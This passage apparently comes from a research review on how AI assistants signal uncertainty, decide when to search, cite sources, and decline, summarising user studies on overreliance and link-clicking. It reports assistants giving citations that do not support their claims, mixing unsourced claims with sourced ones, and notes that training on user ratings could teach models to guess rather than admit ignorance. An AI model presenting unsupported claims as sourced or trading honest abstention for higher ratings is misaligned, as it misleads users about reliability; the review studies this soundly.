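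The evidence against one-sided explanations is stronger. People rated the argument for the answer as the most helpful explanation, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A company that chooses explanations based on how helpful users find them could therefore end up with the most persuasive ones.

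Arguments against an answer can also be persuasive, even when the answer is right. *Arguments that Alter Minds*, by Palta, Rankel and colleagues, collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible people found answers to commonsense questions. On average, model-written arguments for an answer raised its ratings, and arguments against it lowered them. If a chatbot correctly tells our patient not to combine ibuprofen with warfarin, then argues for combining them, it might talk her out of good advice. The diagram in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues also showed claims on both sides, and it didn't improve discrimination.

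### Learning to correct a misleading signal

Regular users might learn to discount what a chatbot tells them if it is always too sure of itself. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour among moving dots. The dots were in fact evenly split, so people could learn only from the AI's stated confidence and immediate feedback on their judgements. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence was reasonable, too high, too low, or reversed, with high confidence meaning a wrong answer.

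| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence within minutes. Of those who saw the reversed signal, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

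Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that separates caution from discrimination. Let s be the AI's stated confidence and v the chance that the person gives it of being right. Then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(s/(1 − s))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Someone who takes the AI's figures at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. A more cautious person has a lower b. A higher w means better discrimination, as long as the AI's confidence is informative.

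After each trial, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to the gap between v, their estimate of the chance that the AI was right, and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). The average participant started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and so gave the AI an 89% chance of being right when it stated 90%. With the average learning rates of the group that saw the overconfident AI, a single mistake at 90% would lower that estimate to about 82%. By the end, this group had become more cautious and more responsive to differences in the AI's stated confidence. They treated a stated 50% as about a 13% chance of being right, compared with 65% at the start.

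The experiment shows what people can learn under nearly ideal conditions. The signal was so informative that a perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. The internal confidence of real models separates right from wrong answers far less cleanly. Participants also got immediate feedback, which chatbot users rarely get. Any correction users learn may stop working when the company replaces the model. A developer would be unwise to leave a chatbot overconfident and expect its users to adjust.

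### Disclaimers on every answer

Many chatbots also display a permanent notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Like a hedge on every answer, it can only make users more cautious in general or prompt them to check.

Of the three methods Bo and colleagues tested, only the disclaimer, which encouraged people to verify the answer, improved discrimination, and only on the logic questions. This may be because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the answer, while someone estimating the number of beans in a jar can't count the ones hidden in the middle. Participants saw the disclaimer on at most four questions, whereas regular users see such a notice every day.

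The position of the notice may not matter much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice and found no significant difference between disclaimers above the text, below it or in bold. But the measure was poor. When asked to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a five-point scale, people gave an average of 3.1 even for passages with no disclaimer, and 3.2 to 3.4 for passages that had one. In written comments, some people took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

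Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) were largely aware that AI makes errors. They gave low marks to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct prompts such as "double-check for accuracy". That preference makes sense, because a notice that is the same on every answer can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by getting them to check. However, the survey measured which wording people liked, not whether they went on to check anything.

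## When should an assistant look something up, and do users check the sources?

A notice to double-check an answer leaves all the checking to users. An assistant can do some of it first by searching for evidence, and can link to the pages it used so users can check the rest.

### Four ways to trigger a search

No assistant has all the numbers needed for the earlier calculation of when a search is worthwhile, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

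Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used the model's word probabilities to decide when to search. In their method, FLARE, the model drafts its next sentence from memory. If any word in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system searches, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Otherwise, the sentence stays. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 takes the system from never searching to searching for every sentence.

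The draft also supplies the search query, which is risky when the draft is wrong. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware, a search for that sentence may bring up pages that seem to support the mistake. FLARE therefore removes the doubtful words from the query or turns them into a question about which university Biden attended.

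FLARE needs no extra training, and in tests with a GPT-3.5 model it was competitive with or better than searching once or at fixed intervals. But like other methods based on word probabilities, it can react to unusual wording and miss confident mistakes.

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to decide, as it writes, whether to search. Special markers added to the model's vocabulary indicate whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports what the model has written, and how useful the response is. When the model produces the search marker, the system fetches several passages, the model drafts a continuation from each, and the other markers help select the best draft. A developer can also set how probable the search marker must be to trigger a search, so that a medical assistant searches more readily than one that helps with personal essays.

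GPT-4 produced the training examples by judging whether documents from the web would improve a response. A smaller model learned to imitate these judgements and added the markers to the training text. The labels therefore describe which requests usually benefit from a search, regardless of what the model trained on them has memorised. That model may search for facts it has memorised and skip searches it needs.

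*Adaptive-RAG* (2024) uses a small classifier to estimate how complex a question is before the model writes anything. Depending on the estimate, the system answers from memory, searches once or searches repeatedly. The researchers had no questions already labelled by complexity, so they labelled them automatically, partly by which approach had produced the right answer. They acknowledge that some labels may be wrong and that a perfect classifier would do noticeably better than theirs.

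*Search-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on questions with a search engine available, which the model can use several times while reasoning. Two models trained this way did 41% and 20% better on average than standard methods of supplying documents. The training doesn't require anyone to label which questions need a search, but it can encourage unnecessary searches. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training often rewards only the final result. Without a penalty for searching, the reward doesn't encourage the model to stop early.

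### From 14% of prompts to 83%

Commercial assistants vary widely in how often they search. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users who donated their chat histories. About 6% of ChatGPT's replies involved a web search, and the share was rising. Travel questions triggered searches more often than health questions. That makes sense if travel facts change faster, but a wrong answer about health can do more harm, which is also a reason to search.

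The researchers then sent the same 1,000 opening messages to four models released between February and May 2026. Other models scored the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5. For the messages that had triggered a search, the researchers also collected answers with search switched off.

| Model | Messages that triggered a search | Factuality with search | Same messages, search off | Messages that triggered no search |
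|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

(An older model from the same company scored each model's answers, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.)

Searching helped three of the models. Claude searched the most, 825 times, and its answers became more complete but slightly less factual on average. Some of those searches probably did help. The scores are rough, because the scoring models came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

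Amani and colleagues conclude that the models are good at recognising when they don't need to search, because their answers scored best on the messages that triggered no search. But those messages may have been easier. The experiment can reveal unnecessary searches, but it can't reveal missed ones because the researchers didn't rerun those messages with search switched on. Nobody knows how many of GPT-5.3-chat's 860 unsearched answers a search would have improved.

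A company can change how often its assistant searches by rewriting its instructions, but only to a limited extent. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's older o4-mini the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the o4-mini instructions raised its searches from 140 to only 169, so most of the difference between the two came from the models themselves.

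### What the extra searches buy

To measure wasted searching, Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half the questions had answers. The other half were about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A response counted as correct if it answered an answerable question correctly or gave no definite answer to an unanswerable one.

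The researchers counted the cost in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write:

cost per correct outcome = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct outcomes

The weights reflect typical prices. Search doubled the average cost per correct outcome, from 382 to 765 tokens. The extra cost can be worthwhile, since accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. But when the researchers let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy rose sharply with the first search and peaked at about seven searches, while the cost kept rising.

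More reasoning was even less efficient on these questions. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the tokens used per correct outcome, from 517 to 1,492, and increased accuracy on answerable questions by half a percentage point. A "deep research" version, which searches at length before writing a report, used about 38,900 tokens per correct outcome. Most of these questions need only a short fact or a short refusal, so they don't show how useful such a system is for a task that needs a report.

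### Does searching make models less willing to decline?

Search also made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues report an average fall of 12.8%, but one small model accounts for most of it. Hermes3-3B declined 61% of these questions without search and only 28% with it. For the other eight models, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by almost 13 percentage points. If correct answers and correct refusals count equally, search would help those eight models overall unless more than about five in six questions were unanswerable.

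The more serious problem is that when a question lacked a necessary detail, those eight models withheld a definite answer only 27% of the time without search and 23% with it. Searching can't supply the missing detail, such as whether the user means Georgia the country or Georgia the US state.

GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones in the same conversation, but it declined about as often as before after a run of unanswerable ones. A user may therefore be more likely to get a bad answer after several good ones, when she has most reason to trust the assistant.

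### Pages that mislead

A search can make an answer worse by returning pages that look relevant but aren't. A search about tigers' eggs returns many pages about tigers or eggs, but few that mention that tigers don't lay eggs. Most writers record what people know and have no reason to list what is unknown or untrue.

Xie and colleagues had a model sort the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models withheld an answer only 16% to 20% of the time when every sorted page seemed to support one, compared with 89% to 99% when every sorted page indicated there was none. The questions themselves may explain part of this gap, since pages are most likely to point out a false premise when it is well known. Pages indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the retrieved material.

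The researchers also changed where the models searched.

| Source | Right on answerable questions | Withheld an answer on unanswerable ones | Tokens per correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web collection without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Poor sources mostly raised the cost, because the models kept searching. Searching the live web gave the highest accuracy but the worst results on unanswerable questions, perhaps because the web has something that looks like an answer to almost any question. The seven-year-old copy of Wikipedia did little harm here, but many of the questions were about facts that don't change, and it would do worse on questions about this year's benefit rates.

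The choice of search engine also affects which pages a model receives. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, and neither site appeared in Claude's. Two assistants can therefore give our patient different answers about ibuprofen because one used a forum and the other a health service's website. She would have trouble noticing this, because ChatGPT received about 43 results per message and cited about four pages, so the citations would not show whether other pages contradicted the cited ones.

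### After a search that settles nothing

The earlier calculations assumed that an assistant's confidence stays the same when its search finds nothing useful. This is a fair simplification only when the search was unlikely to find anything.

Suppose an assistant is 70% confident that two drugs are safe together, and a search finds no mention of an interaction. If it searched a database that lists 95% of known interactions, its confidence should rise to

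0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 98%

If it searched a forum where people mention only 20% of interactions, its confidence should rise to only

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 74%

At the 95% threshold used earlier, the assistant should tell the patient that the combination is safe after the first search but not after the second. This assumes that neither source lists interactions that don't exist. Either way, the assistant should tell her where it looked, because "I found no interaction" is much stronger evidence of safety if the database is complete.

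When pages conflict and one is more recent or closer to the facts, the assistant can follow that one and mention the disagreement. If it can't tell which is right, it should describe both positions without choosing, since picking one would hide a disagreement the user needs to know about. If the pages agree that the answer depends on something about the user, such as her kidney function, the assistant should ask her.

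A simple instruction can make models better at declining unanswerable questions. When Xie and colleagues told six models that declining was a valid response, the models held back on 60% of unanswerable questions, up from 50%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 percentage points, and the cost per correct outcome fell by about a quarter. If the lost right answers all became non-answers and a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the instruction is worthwhile whenever more than about 4% of questions are unanswerable. Adding pages that explained why questions were unanswerable to the collection helped much less, raising the share by under 4 points. The researchers suspect that these pages ranked too low in the results or that misleading pages outnumbered them.

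### Links reduce overreliance, at least when they are good

Searching also lets the assistant show the user its sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some of the researchers who had tested the phrase "I'm not sure, but…" gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links but were told not to do their own searches.

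| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Own answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People followed the bare wrong answers more often than the bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

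Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. With links alone, the share of wrong answers that people followed fell by 10 percentage points. Links also seemed to make people follow right answers more often, though that increase was not significant by itself.

Links alone gave the best results here only because Theta was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would do better with links and an explanation than with links alone. Adding links to an explanation helped in both cases, so a developer who already provides explanations has good reason to add links.

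Most people got this benefit without checking much. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and about 20% for those who had none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so opening a link may explain only part of the difference.

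Of those who opened a link, 63% still followed the wrong answer. The researchers had checked that the linked pages were real and relevant, and found them generally accurate. Evidently, people can open a page and still miss the sentence that matters.

### How often people click

Outside the laboratory, people open far fewer links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had let the Pew Research Center record it in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results. They clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages.

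Google users also clicked ordinary results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits versus 15%) and were more likely to end their browsing session there (26% versus 16%). These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the differences, since Google may show summaries for questions that need less reading.

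The 1% figure is probably a little too low. The researchers collected the search pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed, and counted only the first three links in each. Many searches need no checking because little depends on the answer. But even if the true figure were several times higher, hardly anyone would be using these links to verify a summary.

In one small study, people rarely clicked on sources even when they had a reason to check them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Their satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were poor. Twelve students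 are too few to establish a click rate for the public.

Users also click links for reasons other than checking an answer. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examined the logs of an AI tool for finding and summarising research. Users clicked 5.5% of the links in reports that a model had rated as high quality, and 3.8% of the links in low-quality ones. If users clicked mainly to catch mistakes, the weaker reports should have drawn more clicks, so they were probably looking for something to read.

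These rates are hard to reconcile with what people report about their own habits. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 95% said they verified its answers at least some of the time. Looking for other information online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common methods. Both findings can be true if "some of the time" means one answer in fifty. One interviewee said she probably wouldn't do the extra work when she was in a rush.

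### How often the cited page supports the claim

A user who does open a link may find that the page doesn't support the answer. Auditors measure this by comparing each claim with the page cited for it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations from three AI search engines were accurate. The figure was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode and below 50% for some other research agents.

Later comparisons differ on how much better the best systems are. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used real requests from users of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. The two results can't be averaged because the tests used different questions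 and scoring rules, but real requests seem to be harder than expected.

Invented links have become uncommon. Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of cited addresses were made up. A reader can detect an invented link with one click, but finding out that a real page doesn't support the claim takes several minutes of reading.

The same researchers broke the answers into individual claims and looked for support for each. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the model had retrieved but not cited, so a user who checked every link would not find it. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page and probably came from the model's memory.

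The unsupported claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. An answer with citations therefore mixes sourced claims with equally confident claims from the model's training, which deserve more doubt. A reader who sees four links below a paragraph can't tell which sentences they cover.

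### A check or a mark of authority?

A citation can help users check an answer if they open it, but those who don't mostly take it as a sign that the answer is supported. In the experiment with Theta, adding links to a bare wrong answer raised people's rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, although most people hadn't looked at the pages. When Theta was wrong and gave links, people who opened one rated the justification lower than those who didn't. One interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues took a link as a sign that the AI had really done research.

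References would be a useful sign of reliability if they appeared mainly on reliable answers, but they often don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references in every one of Ouyang and Narechania's repeated trials, which they attributed to a fixed setting. Giving ten references with every answer, like hedging every answer, doesn't help readers tell which answers are reliable.

Signs of authority, such as source icons, seem to have a modest effect on trust, however. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a single chatbot answer, with or without source icons or a statement of confidence. People trusted answers with icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but trust and perceived accuracy often didn't differ from those for an answer with no indicator. They rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.6 versus 3.8 out of 5), and one of the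 wrong answers gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug.

Leaving links closed can also be a reasonable choice. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and c = 4, so turning a wrong outcome into a right one is worth 5 points. If opening a link corrects 13% of wrong answers, as the difference between 37% and 24% suggests, it is worth

0.05 × 0.13 × 5 = 0.03

The user in the earlier example would be right not to check, because the effort, valued at 0.1, outweighs the benefit. At c = 99 the same check would be worth 0.65, and she should check every time. Advice to always verify ignores this difference. Developers could help more by making checks quicker or more likely to expose errors.

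### Making the check cheaper

The obvious improvement is to show the supporting sentence next to the claim, so that users don't have to open a page and search for it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who preferred this to a plain link. One said, "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". Such a small sample is only weak evidence of what people like, and it doesn't show that they would catch more errors.

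*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of showing sources to 372 people writing short essays with an AI's help. One design hid the list of sources behind a button, one put it below each answer, one showed a card with an extract when the user pointed at a citation, and one kept these cards in a sidebar. Everyone had to cite at least four sources, but people opened fewer than one full page per exchange with the AI under every design.

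The pop-up cards fitted best into people's work because users could look at a source and go straight back to writing. But users with the cards also spent the least time reading the full pages, an average of 23 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for those who had to open the hidden list. The preview may have replaced reading, much as a diagram of doubtful steps replaced searching in the medical experiment described earlier. That is a loss if the preview leaves out what the reader needs.

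He and Liu used a model to grade the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar group did worse than the hidden-list group when the AI gave few citations and better when it gave many, with the crossover estimated very roughly at 18 citations in a session. A sidebar probably helps with a long report but clutters the answer to a quick question. The experiment didn't include deliberate errors, so it didn't test which design helps people find them.

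*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a related technique for answers based on data. Users can point at a figure in the answer and see the steps that produced it, without reading code. Two online experiments suggested that this made people's judgements of accuracy depend more on the evidence. The researchers are cautious about its practical value, because someone who recognises a wrong figure may still not know the right one.

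People can also catch errors without a source if the answer contains the evidence. One of Theta's wrong answers claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. An assistant that states its figures and assumptions gives readers a chance to notice such conflicts, though most people didn't.

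Software can do much of the checking before the user sees anything. Amani and colleagues had models judge whether a page supported a claim, and their judgements matched human ones 93% of the time. A developer could run the same test on every sentence of an answer, attach the supporting passage to each, and mark or remove any without one. The extra computing would cost the company more per answer than adding links that nobody opens, which is almost free.

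For our patient, that would mean seeing the ibuprofen leaflet's line about blood thinners beside the advice, instead of a link to the whole leaflet. The software should copy the line from the page, because a model that rewrites it could introduce the kind of error she is trying to catch. She would still depend on the assistant to pick the right line. An accurate quotation about the maximum dose for healthy adults would look just as convincing but wouldn't cover taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

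## What do people do when an assistant declines to answer?

When an assistant searches, finds nothing it can quote, and tells our patient that it doesn't know, she still has to decide whether to take ibuprofen for her sore back. She can go without it, guess, reword the question, try another system, or call a pharmacist. In the earlier calculations, we assumed that she either waits or guesses. There is some evidence on what people really do, but most of it comes from interviews or from people who had no assistant.

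### Rewording the question or going to Google

AVA is an assistant that uses a library of World Bank reports to answer questions about policy and development. If the reports don't support an answer, it replies that it doesn't know, gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied its use by more than 2,200 people in 2025 and interviewed 20 of them.

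One interviewee reworded his questions until he got a result. Another took a non-answer as a sign that nobody had done the research, and called it "half of the answer". A third moved to Perplexity when AVA's library couldn't help, and a fourth said that if the non-answers continued, "I'm just going to go and use Google." One interviewee had moved in the other direction, turning to AVA after ChatGPT gave him false information.

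These accounts of people's own habits don't show how common each response is. About 27% of users came back for a second session, but the researchers didn't compare users who had received a non-answer with those who hadn't. Users who left in annoyance after their first "I don't know" were also unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

AVA's users are a poor guide to what our patient will do, because a policy analyst without a source usually has to keep looking, while the patient can guess. The best evidence on guessing comes from experiments on something else.

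### Five experiments with wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how access to an AI changes people's readiness to admit ignorance. Across the experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer.

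Some participants could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked questions that the model nearly always got wrong, and after the first experiment they showed recorded wrong answers instead of running it live. So following the advice was a mistake, though following a good assistant is often sensible. In the fourth study the advice appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results.

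| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic advice, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
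| 4: automatic advice, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People rated their confidence only in Study 2, where the unpaid groups averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

In the unpaid part of Study 3, people answered 40% of the questions wrong without AI and 87% with it. Of the 47 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, about 30 replaced an "I don't know" and about 17 replaced a right answer, so some people evidently got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own.

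Payment helped a little. People earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, which is Chow's scoring with c = 1. In Study 3, payment reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. But those with access to it still got 76% of the questions wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase declining less when AI was available, but it raised the rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI.

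Some of the drop in declining may reflect effort more than judgement. The researchers counted blank boxes and random typing as declining, and a hurried participant who would have left a box blank could copy the AI's answer instead. The experiments also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right, in which case fewer people saying "I don't know" could be an improvement.

### Having no AI and having one that declines

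The results strongly support withholding answers that are probably wrong. If the AI in Study 3 had shown no answers, and people had then behaved like the group without AI, they would have made fewer than half as many errors and given about two and a half times as many right answers. The AI should have declined even if its users would then have guessed, because people without AI who answered were right about 41% of the time, far more often than the AI.

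However, none of the five studies included an AI that declined to answer. Someone who asks an assistant and gets "I don't know" learns that the question is hard, which might make her more cautious than someone who never had an assistant. She might also put off thinking about the question while she waits, then guess out of impatience. If the assistant has answered her other questions, its declining this one could change how much she trusts those answers. Testing these possibilities would require a third group, whose assistant declined the same six questions.

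Until someone runs that test, the groups without AI give a rough idea of how often people guess. When nobody paid them for accuracy, they attempted between 56% and 83% of the questions, although declining carried no penalty. If users who get no answer behave the same way, most will guess, and the assistant's declining will help much less than it would if they waited. Our patient has more reason to wait, though, because a wrong answer about a film has no consequences.

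### Disliking the reply without disliking the system

Developers sometimes worry that users will think less of an assistant that admits ignorance. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this by having 599 people rate an AI's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. The AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions. When it declined, some people saw only "I am unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that what it found was conflicting.

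People were least satisfied with the non-answers. Those given without a reason scored 1.2 out of 5, while wrong answers scored about 3, even though people rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

But their opinion of the system as a whole hardly changed. A rating that combined trustworthiness, usefulness, intention to use the system again and other qualities didn't differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people with a strong need for closure (a dislike of ambiguity and unsettled questions), who rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher than the ones that sometimes declined.

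Users penalize an assistant for honestly declining to answer, but mostly by giving that reply a low rating. These ratings can still do harm because developers use them to train models. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn that guessing gets higher ratings than declining.

The experiment also made wrong answers unusually harmless. Participants hadn't asked the questions, didn't act on the answers, and learned only at the end that some answers were deliberately false. A patient hospitalized after taking two drugs on bad advice would presumably give a different rating.

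Nahar and colleagues also found that when an AI sometimes declined to answer, people rated its other answers no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. The participants were right not to trust it more, because its other answers were no more reliable. The researchers had rotated the non-answers among the questions, and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. People might trust an assistant's answers more if it declined mainly when it would have been wrong.

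### Reasons, alternatives and referrals

People found non-answers more acceptable when the assistant gave a reason, but only if non-answers were rare. When two of 18 replies were non-answers, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons people saw.

Offering an alternative may help more. In a 2024 experiment by Wester and colleagues, people found refusals that offered to discuss a related topic less frustrating than plain refusals. One AVA user thought "I don't know" sounded rude and wanted the assistant to ask "do you mean?", while others wanted it to point them to outside sources.

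These studies measured which responses people like, but none measured whether a reason or a referral makes people less likely to guess. A referral seems the most promising, since it gives the user something to do next, but it has the least evidence. If the assistant tells our patient "I couldn't find this combination in the drug labels I checked, but a pharmacist can look at your full list of medicines," she knows where it looked and whom to ask. The reason has to be true. Nahar and colleagues assigned theirs at random, but an assistant that made up a plausible reason would give the user false information as well as failing to answer.

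### Taking the next piece of advice

A non-answer may also affect what users do with later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as picking a credit card. For each decision, people chose an option, saw a message from an AI, and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. In the last two decisions, the AI recommended a sound option that differed from each person's first choice.

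Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, 53% accepted this late advice if the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, 68% accepted it with the silences and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated skilled group was only a quarter of the participants, so the two differences roughly cancel out across the whole sample.

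Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept the experts from losing patience with the AI. When their first choice was poor, experts who always got advice accepted it less as the session went on (down from 57% to 41%), while acceptance rose slightly among experts who got it only some of the time (from 61% to 67%). Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, because experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but they estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

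The comparison also makes silence look better than it should. On two of the middle decisions, the group that always got advice was told to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked another good one. That advice was often unnecessary, so it is not surprising that people who considered themselves experts tired of it. But when an assistant declines because it lacks an answer, the user still has to find one. Our patient, who doesn't claim to know about drug interactions, is closer to the group whose acceptance, if anything, fell.

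### Leaving out or blurring the doubtful parts

An assistant that is sure of only part of its answer can give that part and withhold the rest. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this with 148 employees of their own company, IBM. Each participant read four AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about its subject was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

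| Treatment of the doubtful facts | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Left unmarked, with reliable facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Removed and replaced with "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Making a fact vague could mean changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Removing the doubtful facts or making them vague raised trust significantly compared with all three other versions. For accuracy, both methods were significantly better only than highlighting the doubtful facts. The treatments did not significantly affect people's wish to use the system or how often they opened the source.

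In this experiment, the AI deserved the extra trust. The researchers used human fact-checkers' labels to find the errors, so the edited biographies contained no wrong facts. A real assistant would have to rely on its own imperfect estimates. If it removed 80% of the wrong facts and mistakenly removed 15% of the right ones, a text with 57 right facts and 43 wrong ones would be left with about 48 right and 9 wrong. The edited text would deserve more trust than the original, but about 15% of its facts would still be wrong, and nothing would show which ones.

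The test also favored the edited texts. Readers have some reason to reject a claim they can't find in the biography, and doing so was reliable in this experiment because the researchers had removed only false claims. An imperfect filter would also remove some true claims, and the same habit would lead people to reject them.

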